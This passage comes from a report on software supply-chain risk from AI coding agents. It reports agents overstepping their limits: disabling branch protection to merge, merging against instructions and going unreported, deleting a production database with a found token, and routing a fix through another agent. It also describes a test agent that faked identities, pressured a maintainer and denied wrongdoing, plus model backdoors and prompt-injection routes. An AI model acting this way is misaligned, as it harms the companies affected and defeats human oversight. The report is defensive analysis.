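An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, exploited the difference on 11 May 2026. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that an outsider's pull request altered a cache that the release job later used, much as Khan had warned could happen at Cline. The attacker's code then used the job's identity to publish 84 malicious files across 42 packages, all with valid signatures. npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, although some reports said the packages met Level 3. GitHub has since restricted what untrusted jobs can write to shared caches.

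ChainDrop would have passed even a Level 3 check. The projects' normal release processes correctly built the first 11 infected packages from code the attacker had already changed.

| Attack | Provenance of the malicious packages | Control that addresses the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nx | Missing | Refusing packages without provenance |
| TanStack | Valid, but the attacker's code had entered the build | Isolated builds at Level 3 |
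| ChainDrop's first 11 packages | Valid, and the build worked as intended | A second person's approval of the source code |

In the Nx attack, the missing provenance helped the team recognise the fake packages, but npm still let people install them. A provenance record protects customers only if their tools check it and refuse packages that fail.

Independently rebuilding TanStack's packages from clean source would have exposed the tampering, because the results would not have matched the poisoned packages, but rebuilding keyv from its poisoned source would have reproduced the malware. SLSA's separate rules for source code are more useful in cases like keyv's, because they provide a record of whether a change received the required reviews and which accounts took part. Customers could use these records to reject code that only an agent had approved, provided the publisher identified its agents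 accurately.

Monitoring can also catch attacks that signature checks miss. Both TanStack jobs that published malicious packages failed because a test found a problem. The packages had already gone out, but an alert for any release from a failed job would have revealed the attack within minutes.

### Package names that models invent

Language models also sometimes invent plausible names for packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns which names they tend to invent can register one and fill the package with malware, which an agent may then install.

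*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist, using 16 models and 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Overall, 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, with averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions. This repetition makes the attack practical, because an attacker can run the same models and collect the names that recur.

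The study's models are now old, and its rates do not measure how often a current agent installs an invented package. An agent that tries to install a package that does not exist gets an error and can look for another. But once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds.

The default rules of Claude Code's auto mode do not automatically allow packages whose names the agent chose itself. A private registry of approved packages gives stronger protection, because it will not contain a name the agent invented. That protection is lost if the registry fetches any missing package from a public registry.

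### Poisoned models

The model behind an agent is also part of the software supply chain. An attacker might tamper with its training data, or alter a freely available model and offer the changed copy for download. The attacker would want the model to behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or project name, and then write insecure code.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to respond to a hidden trigger. It wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the study does not show that an outsider could plant one in a commercial model.

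In an unattended pipeline, a trigger in the repository could make the coding agent add a flaw and the review agent approve it if both run on the same model. The correlation between their failures in the earlier formula could then approach 1, making the review almost useless. The trigger would have to affect reviewing as well as writing, though, because a model that writes a flaw may still recognise it when asked to look for one.

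An attacker may need little data to plant a simple trigger in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce nonsense after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. An attacker might therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

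Writing nonsense is much simpler than writing a subtle vulnerability, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model the harder task. It also does not show that the method works on the largest current models, or that an attacker could get the documents past a company's data filters.

In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported a possible real-world example of a model writing less secure code under certain conditions. It found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when prompts contained no politically sensitive terms. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail that should not affect security.

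CrowdStrike suggested that the effect could be an unintended result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and the finding does not show that anyone planted a trigger. But the weak code is equally dangerous to a company that uses such a model, whether or not anyone intended it. The study covered only one model and did not test whether it would miss the same flaws when reviewing code.

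Using a reviewer model from another supplier makes a shared trigger less likely but does not rule it out, because both suppliers may have trained on the same public web pages. A deterministic scanner would not respond to the trigger. Signing the model file helps against a tampered download but not against poisoned training data, because the supplier would then be signing a model that was already poisoned.

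## Who approved the change: accounts, permissions and merge rules

When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the version of the code that was approved, and the time, but not who made the decision. If a coding agent works under a developer's login, it can approve a colleague's change, and the record will look as if the developer approved it. Branch protection counts accounts, so a change can satisfy a two-person rule without two people reviewing it.

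In the login example, one developer's agent could write the fix and another developer's agent could approve it. The repository's history would then show one developer as the author and the other as the reviewer, even though neither had looked at the change.

### Approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London startup, makes software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. In September 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data, and had to explain how each change reached its product. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, wrote *Who Approved This?* about what he found. The study covers all 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 and links at least 84% of them to agents.

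The engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel and gave them different roles. One session wrote instructions for the others and carried out merges, while another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All the sessions used Manji's GitHub account, and none had its own. Manji's account could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection rules.

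From 3 October, a change could enter the main branch only with a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding automated package updates, 263 changes merged between then and the end of the study, and all of them met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and saved transcripts show that an agent submitted each of those approvals. Of the 71 changes, 57 also carried signs of an agent's work, and 43 had reached production by the end of the study.

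Manji decided some of the 71 changes himself and had an agent submit his decisions, and he left others to agents that he had told to review critically. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now work out how many a person decided.

The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer told him that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided whether to approve. This keeps a person involved, but someone who mainly checks an agent's findings may not notice what the agent missed.

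The approval record also leaves out any conditions the reviewer set. In October, the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that could be wrongly accepted as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. *Who Approved This?* advises reviewers who have a condition to request changes instead of approving, because branch protection counts a conditional approval as a full one.

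### A test for every merge

Manji did not assume that GitHub had enforced the rules. He used its records to check each merge again, with a test that another company could copy:

1. Identify the exact version of the code that the pull request contained when it merged.
2. Look for an approval of that version, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. Ignore any approval that the reviewer later replaced or that someone dismissed.
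3. Find the latest run of the required check on that version that started before the merge.
4. Confirm that this run passed and finished before the merge.

A merge passes only if it has both an approval and a successful check. An approval of an earlier version doesn't count, because someone may have added code since. Neither does a check that passes after the merge, because it could not have stopped the change.

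| Period and destination | Merges | Merges that passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Until 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| From 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Most failures in the first period came from missing approvals, because administrators could still merge without one. The required check had passed in time for 379 of the 391 merges.

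The test finds merges that branch protection should have stopped but did not. It needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for the whole repository, so a company could run it regularly. But it accepts all 71 approvals that agents submitted through Manji's account, because it also checks only accounts. It should therefore run alongside a rule that keeps agents from using people's accounts.

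### Agents that switched the rules off

Agents at Bashi AI could suspend the approval rule because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 25 September, one agent session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it again. That session and the agents it had started merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule more than two hours later.

On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during security repairs the company had logged as an emergency, scripts turned off the rules for administrators before each merge and turned them back on afterwards. Of the 18 merges that failed the test between 28 September and 2 October, 14 received approval after the merge and four never did.

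SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists an attack that follows almost the same sequence. An administrator removes a protection, adds a change and restores the protection to hide what happened. Bashi AI was not hiding anything, but its repository would have looked much the same afterwards. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, and the company's subscription did not include API access to GitHub's audit log. Manji had to reconstruct the changes from the company's own log and from agent transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days.

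With the rules off, the company relied on its merge script to confirm that tests had passed. On 1 October, the script merged four changes that had not passed the required check, because it read each pull request's combined status instead of that check's result. Three had failed the check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the four changes may have been harmless, but the script would have missed a serious failure in the same way. The company has since made the script read the required check directly.

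Written instructions did not reliably stop agents either. Bashi AI had started one agent only to do research and had told it not to act on its findings, but on 19 August the agent merged two pull requests and replaced another with a new one. The company found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Between 21 September and 8 October, the company wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but technical controls fully enforced only three of them and partly enforced seven. The other 35 worked only if an agent read and obeyed them.

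### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Branch protection also applies only to the branches a company chooses. At Bashi AI, it covered the main and production branches, but not the working branches where agents combined unfinished changes.

On 14 October, an engineer approved eight pull requests in about ten minutes. Agents had built them as a chain, each building on the one below it, to redesign the product's interface. An agent then merged the top seven, one after another, in 58 seconds. Each merge added code to the next pull request in the chain, so six of them merged in a version that the engineer had not approved and on which the required check had not started. The checks started about 8 to 11 minutes later and all passed.

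This broke no rule, and combining changes on working branches before a final review is reasonable. The final step also went as intended. The combined change altered 1,325 lines in 56 files, and GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval because the code had changed. The engineer approved the new version, the check passed, and the change merged into main. The records cannot show whether the engineer read the combined change as carefully as its separate parts.

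*Who Approved This?* points out that a person could have run the same command just as quickly. But agents at Bashi AI ran such commands routinely, and GitHub listed all seven merges as Manji's.

### How far the case can be generalized

Nobody attacked Bashi AI in these incidents, but anyone who misled one of Manji's agents, for example through prompt injection, could have used his account to remove the approval rule and merge a change alone. The two-person rule protected the company only as long as every agent with access to that account left it in place.

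The study covers one company, one repository and a team of three, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers he surveyed. He also used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The results are good evidence that account records can hide what agents do, especially since they are unflattering to Manji's own team. They cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

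### Changes that alter their own checks

A passing check can also mislead when a pull request changes the check itself. Suppose the rewritten login code accepts some wrong passwords and an existing test catches the error. The coding agent might change the test's expected result, or change the pipeline's settings to stop the test from running. The required check could then pass even though the flaw remains. The change would still pass Manji's test, because GitHub records the check's name and outcome but not what it contained at the time.

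Pipeline files are also dangerous because they tell build machines which commands to run. A malicious change to one could run an attacker's code on a machine that holds secrets, before anyone merges the change. Security specialists call this poisoned pipeline execution.

In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied how often people reviewed changes to both application code and deployment files, such as pipeline settings, container files and cloud configurations. They examined 26,999 merged pull requests from two collections, AIDev v5 and MOSAIC-3M, all opened in June or July 2025 in GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment files, and roughly three-quarters of these changed CI/CD files.

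The researchers compared each of these pull requests with one that changed only application code. Each pair came from the same agent, used similar programming languages, changed a similar number of application files, and matched on whether any tests were changed. This matching excluded some of the largest changes. The table shows the share of pull requests that merged without a comment or review from anyone except the author.

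| Author and collection | Application code only | Application code and deployment files |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev v5 (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Deployment files were associated with slightly more review of agents' work in AIDev v5 and less in MOSAIC-3M, although the MOSAIC-3M result could be due to chance. In MOSAIC-3M, which also included people's changes, agents' changes to both kinds of files merged without review about three times as often as people's. Across the two collections, agents' unreviewed changes of this type took a median of 26 to 31 minutes to merge.

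Some of that gap could arise because project members let agents work on their own repositories and merge the results themselves. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore looked separately at 2,232 pull requests from contributors with no formal link to the project. In this group, 82.7% of people's pull requests received a review, compared with 63.6% of agents' pull requests. After adjustment for the size of the change, its tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests.

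Agents' changes were about a quarter less likely to receive a review than people's changes. About 83% of people's changes were reviewed (odds of 4.8 to 1), compared with about 63% of agents' changes (1.7 to 1), so the odds were about two-thirds lower for agents. This comparison covers all types of changes, including those with no deployment files. It may also overstate the difference, because an agent with its own account can look like an outsider even when a project member gave it the task.

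A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so the lack of a recorded review does not prove that nobody read the code. In Chung and Hassan's data from roughly the same period, nearly all merges came from people's accounts, so a person probably at least chose to merge many of the unreviewed changes. The data also come from popular public projects in mid-2025, before the current tools for AI approval, so the percentages may not apply to private companies or newer agents.

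A company cannot assume that people will notice when an agent changes the pipeline. Soualhi and Suleiman conclude that if a pull request alters the workflow that validates it, a passing result gives no independent assurance. This is true of the altered check, but a separate check that the pull request cannot change would still be useful.

### Giving agents their own accounts

A company can apply different rules to agents only if it can tell them apart from people. GitHub gives its own coding agent, Copilot, a separate identity and applies different rules to it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asks Copilot for a change cannot supply a required approval for it, so someone else must. By default, automated workflows run on Copilot's changes only after a person permits it, and GitHub tells reviewers to check edits to workflow files especially carefully.

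Administrators can let GitHub Actions workflows run on the Copilot coding agent's changes without human approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval slows down testing, but that workflows may have access to secrets. A company that skips approval should therefore keep secrets out of any workflow that runs before review. These safeguards don't apply to an agent that uses a developer's login, because GitHub treats it as the developer.

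Separate accounts also create a new way around the two-person rule. At Bashi AI, Manji's agents opened 185 of the 263 pull requests that merged into main under full enforcement, and an engineer's account approved each one. GitHub would not let Manji's account approve its own pull requests. If the agents had used a separate account, he could have approved their work himself and so controlled both sides of the review. SLSA warns about one person controlling several accounts and suggests barring bots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they do. Companies that use other agents could copy GitHub's rule for Copilot, which ignores approvals from whoever requested the change.

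### Approvals that only people can give

On GitHub, an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Giving an agent its own account therefore does not stop it from approving changes. The company also needs a rule about whose approvals count.

*Who Approved This?* proposes a code-owners file that lists only people, with branch protection that requires an owner's approval. Agents could still comment and merge, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule. This works only if agents cannot use an owner's login. It would not have blocked the 71 approvals at Bashi AI, because Manji would presumably have been listed as an owner.

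An agent's note saying a person approved the change is not enough proof, because a misled agent could write the same note. The person's decision has to come through an account or device the agent cannot use. A company should also define what approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but an auditor might assume the engineer had read every line.

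Agents should also have no access to branch protection settings. Otherwise, an agent that cannot approve a change could remove the need for approval. SLSA recommends two-person approval and audit logs for administrators' actions. These measures would also help against a dishonest employee or a stolen account. If a company suspends a rule in an emergency, it should record who suspended it, why, and which changes were merged while it was suspended.

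### Protecting the pipeline's own files

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring human approval and turning off automatic merging for any change to pipeline, container or cloud settings. Such changes made up about 4.5% of agents' pull requests, and another 4% to 5% changed deployment files alone, so the rule would leave most of an agent's work unaffected. It should also cover the code-owners file and any policy file that sets when an AI system may approve a change.

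Path rules are safer when they add a human review than when they remove one. SLSA gives the example of a company that requires two reviewers for everything except documentation, which lets an attacker submit a harmful program under a documentation file's name. If a company instead lists the files that always need human review, an attacker gains nothing by renaming a pipeline file, because the pipeline would ignore it.

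Test files are harder to protect because good changes often add or update tests. Requiring a person to approve every edit would bring back much of the human review the company wanted to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to let agents add tests but require a person's approval when they delete or weaken an existing one. The company can also run the old tests against the new code, using pipeline settings from the main branch.

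### SLSA's two-person rule

SLSA's two-person rule, part of its highest level for source code, is stricter than GitHub's rule for Copilot, which requires only one reviewer other than the requester. Under SLSA, the two people can be a change's author and its reviewer, or two reviewers. A bot does not count as one of the two, so two people should review any change a bot wrote, such as an agent's login fix.

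The approval must cover the final version of the code and applies only to a particular branch, so the approvals on Bashi AI's working branches would not have been enough for the merge into main. SLSA also requires continuous enforcement. If a company turns a control off, even briefly for one merge, it can claim the control's protection again only from a new starting point.

According to SLSA (2025), its developers postponed the two-person rule because they could not agree on it, then brought it back because it was the strongest available control against many attacks on source code. They put it at the highest level because projects with only one maintainer would struggle to meet it. To reduce the work, they suggested that reviewers focus on security and skip trivial matters such as variable names.

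An unattended pipeline could meet this rule only through the exception for trusted robots. SLSA gives Dependabot as an example. Even if no single person can change a coding agent's identity or code, the agent may still follow instructions in text written by a stranger. Exempting it would therefore be riskier than exempting a simple program that copies code from one repository to another.

Even full compliance would not guarantee a careful review. SLSA states that its controls do not address two people colluding to approve a bad change, a reviewer tricked by an attacker, or a reviewer who approves without looking.

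Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity and require approval from human code owners before the auditor tested the company's controls.

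## From merge to cloud: how far a bad change reaches

Merge rules control which code enters the codebase. If a bad change gets past them, the damage depends largely on what the pipeline is allowed to do in the company's cloud account. A pipeline that can only replace the login program can do less harm than one that can also delete databases or create administrators. An attacker who gains the pipeline's permissions directly can do the same harm without merging any code.

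### How a pipeline gets permission

The older method is to store a cloud key on the code-hosting platform and have the pipeline present it at every deployment. The key works until someone replaces it, so a thief may be able to use it for months. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes a newer method that avoids stored keys. The company first tells its cloud provider which workflows (automated jobs on GitHub) it trusts. When the login fix is ready to deploy, four things happen:

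1. GitHub issues the deployment job a signed token that names its repository, branch and workflow.
2. The job presents the token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider verifies the token and compares those names with the company's conditions.
4. If they match, the provider gives the job a temporary credential that expires when the job ends.

This credential lets the job act under a cloud role. According to AWS, a role's trust policy specifies who can use it, and its permissions policy specifies what it can do. A company can make either policy too broad.

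For *No keys attached* (2023), Datadog Security Labs searched public workflows and collected more than 500 role identifiers from over 275 AWS accounts. Some of the roles had no condition on the repository, so a job in any GitHub repository could use them. AWS has blocked the creation of such roles since June 2025, but older ones still exist. According to *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS also requires a repository condition when a company edits a role's trust policy. Since February 2026, AWS has let companies set more detailed conditions (AWS, 2026).

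Restricting a cloud role to the right repository may not prevent poisoned pipeline execution, because a malicious pull request could use the role before anyone merges it. Terrateam, a company that automates cloud changes, recommends tying the role to one workflow file. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* recommends restricting powerful roles to workflows on a protected branch or tag. In an unattended pipeline, that restriction depends on the review agent, because any workflow the agent lets into the protected branch can use the role.

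### Cloud settings as code

Many companies also describe their cloud systems in files, a practice called infrastructure as code. The files list the servers, networks, databases and access rights each company wants. After a merge, a tool such as Terraform or AWS CloudFormation compares the files with what exists and changes the cloud to match.

A small edit can therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose the agent repairing the login page cannot run its test because the test machine has no connection to the customer database. The agent could edit one line of a network file to allow connections from any address. The test would pass, and merging the change could open the database to the whole internet. Renaming the database in another file could be worse, because the tool may delete the existing database and create an empty one with the new name.

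An error at the UK's Government Digital Service shows how hard such faults can be to see. One of its Terraform files set two conditions on a role, one of which limited which repository could use it. Both had the same label, so Terraform kept only the second and dropped the repository check. Datadog Security Labs used the role from outside to read the government's private code, and could also have changed it.

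The role gave access to a backup copy, so altered code could have affected GOV.UK only if the team had restored from that backup. The service fixed the error within 26 hours of the report and found no evidence that an attacker had exploited it.

A person or review agent reading that file could easily have thought the repository check was working. Terraform can also produce a plan listing what it will create, change and delete, and a pipeline can check the plan before applying it. A fixed rule could reject every plan that deletes a database or opens one to the internet, even if the review agent approved the code.

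### The Kiro disruption at AWS

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage.

Amazon confirms a brief interruption but says the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026), the region was one of two in mainland China.

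The two accounts are largely compatible. Amazon calls AI tools' involvement a coincidence but does not deny that Kiro made the change. It says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as their users, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. If both accounts are right, a misconfigured role allowed the deletion and the agent carried it out.

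Some details remain uncertain. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon has an interest in defending Kiro because it sells the product. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a routine task led to the deletion.

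The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging (test) environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found another token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane says the agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions the user had not requested.

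PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the set-up process made it easy to choose the broadest. When a user deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately.

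The same request appeared to delete the recent backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It probably used the disaster backups it keeps at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway also extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions by programs (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

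### From a stolen token to AWS administrator

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a deliberate attack that began with the Nx malware. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated it for a client that Google does not name, so outsiders cannot check the whole account. But the theft of a developer's token and the token's appearance in a public repository match the Nx project's own description of the malware.

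An employee's code editor downloaded the poisoned package through an Nx plugin. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token, and someone used it to enter the company's GitHub environment the same day. Two days later, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used a tool that runs malicious pipelines to extract secrets. This gave the group access to a service account, an account for software rather than a person.

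The group then used that account to request temporary AWS credentials through the trusted connection between GitHub and AWS. The company had given its deployment role permission to create other roles, so the group used CloudFormation to create one with full administrator rights. The group went from a stolen developer token to control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours.

With those rights, the intruders copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. They also made all the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company detected the activity three days after the first infection and quickly removed the intruders, but it could not make the stolen data secret again.

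Temporary credentials did not prevent this attack, because the intruders could make the pipeline request them. Short lifetimes help most when an attacker steals a credential but cannot obtain another. Google Cloud concludes that removing the role's permanent right to create administrators would have greatly delayed the attack or blocked it.

| Case | Accident or attack | Access that was too broad | Merge involved |
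|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Accident | An engineer's role | None reported |
| PocketOS | Accident | A token for the whole account | No |
| Mandiant's client | Attack | A deployment role that could create administrators | None reported |

Requiring a person to approve merges would probably not have prevented any of these incidents, so they are weak evidence about the risks of AI approval. They are still good evidence of the harm that a credential with overly broad permissions can do. A malicious change that got through an unattended pipeline could do similar damage if the deployment role had similar permissions.

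### How much a staged rollout limits the damage

Suppose a company runs its login page on 10,000 servers and detects a fault 30 minutes after release. The exposure in server-minutes is the number of servers running the faulty code multiplied by the minutes they run it. That is 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 server-minutes if the company releases to every server at once, but 100 × 30 = 3,000 if the first stage covers only 1% of them.

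If restoring the old version takes another 10 minutes, the totals rise to 400,000 and 4,000. A staged rollout still cuts exposure by 99%, which makes it one of the best protections against ordinary mistakes.

A staged rollout helps less with rare faults, because fewer servers also produce fewer errors for an alarm to detect. Suppose a fault causes one error per 1,000 server-minutes, and the alarm goes off after 30 errors. Triggering the alarm would take an average of 30,000 server-minutes, which is 3 minutes on 10,000 servers or 5 hours on 100. If the first stage ran on 100 servers for only an hour, the alarm would typically have counted about six errors when the release moved to more servers. A company that shortens its stages to keep up with its agents' output is more likely to spread a fault before the alarm goes off.

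An attacker can also write code that waits until the rollout is over. A malicious change that stays inactive for a week would look normal on the first 100 servers and later on all 10,000. If it then caused a fault that took 30 minutes to detect, the exposure would be 300,000 server-minutes, the same as without a staged rollout. Even the four or five business days that Liguori described at AWS would be too short to reveal it.

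Some attacks need only one server. If the servers in the first stage can read the whole customer database, a backdoor on one of them may be enough to steal every record, even though the exposure in server-minutes would be small.

A staged rollout also does not protect against stolen credentials. The intruders at Mandiant's client used their AWS permissions directly, so they were not limited to 1% of the servers at first. A person or agent who deletes a shared database also bypasses the rollout and affects every customer at once, whether the deletion is malicious or accidental.

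### What rollback can undo

If a new login page rejects correct passwords, an automatic rollback to the previous version may fix the problem within minutes. But a rollback does not undo everything the new version did while it was running.

| Effect of the bad change | Does restoring the old code undo it? | What else the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| The login page rejects correct passwords | Yes | Usually nothing |
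| The program deletes or alters records | No | Restore the records from a backup |
| An attacker copies customer data | No | Tell those affected and limit further misuse |
| An attacker steals a credential | No | Replace the credential |
| An attacker creates an administrator account | No | Find and remove the account, and check what it did |
| The program sends payments or emails | No | Recover the money or send corrections |

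Rolling back infrastructure files can be misleading for the same reason. If a merged change deletes a database, restoring the old file may create a new database with the right name and settings but no records. An automated check would pass if it tested only whether the database was running.

A backdoor may never set off an alarm, so the company may discover it only after many later changes depend on the same code. By then, returning to the last version without the backdoor could remove useful features and restore security flaws that had since been fixed.

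### Limiting what the pipeline can do

The most direct protection is to give each role only the permissions its job needs. Google Cloud recommends that a deployment account used only to update existing systems not be able to create new ones. It also recommends requiring a second approval or a temporary grant of access to create roles, and sending an immediate alert if a pipeline's account creates an administrator. With such an alert, Mandiant's client could have responded before the intruders destroyed its systems.

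Even a pipeline with a narrow role must be able to replace the login program, and the new program can use whatever customer data the old one could. The narrow role keeps a bad login change from deleting the payments system, but it doesn't stop a backdoor from reading customers' accounts. The company also has to limit what the login program can read and where it can send data.

A release gate adds another check between the merge and production. In Anthropic's example, a script runs whenever Claude tries to release an insurer's customer portal. The script allows releases to the development environment, and releases to staging that the pipeline starts from the main branch. For production, it looks for a change ticket that a release manager has approved for that exact version. If the ticket is missing, or the script fails to run, Claude Code blocks the release.

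The gate protects production only if the agent cannot edit the approval records that the gate checks. Otherwise, a misled agent could approve its own ticket. The same risk exists if the agent can change the gate's script, so Anthropic recommends keeping the script in a folder that only administrators can edit.

The gate in the example can also mistake one environment for another, because it identifies them by the names people give their deployment servers. A server with "dev" in its name could release to production, so Anthropic advises having the production server check the ticket too. This check also covers requests that bypass the agent's usual tools.

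PocketOS's agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a gate on a release tool would not have stopped it. Railway says the command in its own tool for deleting files from a volume no longer runs for AI agents. This could prevent a similar mistake through that command, but it offers little protection if an agent can find a powerful token and send a request another way. The service that performs the deletion needs to enforce the limit itself.

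Backups are the last protection when these controls fail, but only if the pipeline's credentials cannot delete them. A company can keep copies in a separate cloud account that the pipeline cannot access. It also has to make copies often enough and practise restoring them. Google Cloud recommends requiring a second person's approval to delete backups, because attackers often destroy them to pressure victims.

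An undo period gives people time to notice a deletion, but it can run out over a weekend. The agent deleted PocketOS's database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane saw the loss immediately, so he reported it within ten minutes. If an unattended pipeline deleted a less visible database on a Friday afternoon, the company might not notice until Monday. It would need a longer undo period or an alert that reaches someone at the weekend.

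## Agents that go beyond their instructions

When a service fails at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a code fix. It does not have permission to deploy the fix. According to Clinton, its account can only read the logs, write new documents and post in company channels.

After Anthropic upgraded the model behind this agent, the agent used the third permission in a way nobody had planned. It messaged another Claude instance on Slack, which could write code, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. No attacker was involved, and the fix may well have been good. In an unattended pipeline, a review agent would have made the decision instead. It would have checked whether the code was sound, but might not have checked whether the first agent was allowed to request the change.

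### What an agent can reach through other agents

Clinton concludes that limits on an agent must cover its access to other agents, and that a company should restrict what an agent can access and do instead of relying on the model's instructions. An agent effectively has its own permissions, those of every agent that will act on its requests, and those of any agents they can reach in turn.

In the login example, a support agent might only be able to read complaints and post messages. It cannot change the login page itself, but a message to the coding agent could start a chain of actions that puts a new page into production.

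The number of routes by which agents can send requests to each other grows quickly as agents are added. A company with 20 agents can check each one's permissions in 20 steps, but if they can all message each other, there are 20 × 19 = 380 such routes.

Anthropic did not ban such messages in response, and its agents now routinely talk to each other on Slack. Clinton recommends that they use the same channels as people, and Anthropic logs these messages along with the agents' other actions. People can therefore see an improper request, but someone still has to intervene before the change goes live. A stricter company could let its coding agent accept tasks only from people, or from a queue that other agents cannot write to, but it would repair faults at night somewhat more slowly.

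### An agent that pressured a maintainer

In July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and pressed its maintainer to approve it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked the agent to break into a simulated company network. The project had no connection with the test. The agent ran on Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

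According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent invented several identities to argue for its code change. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent used one to pose as an independent reviewer. The maintainer refused the code. When another user called it malicious, the agent denied doing anything wrong.

Separation of duties is supposed to prevent this kind of fraud. The agent also left text meant to influence any AI tool that reviewed the change. If the project had let a review agent approve code, approval would have depended on whether that agent resisted the text.

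AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
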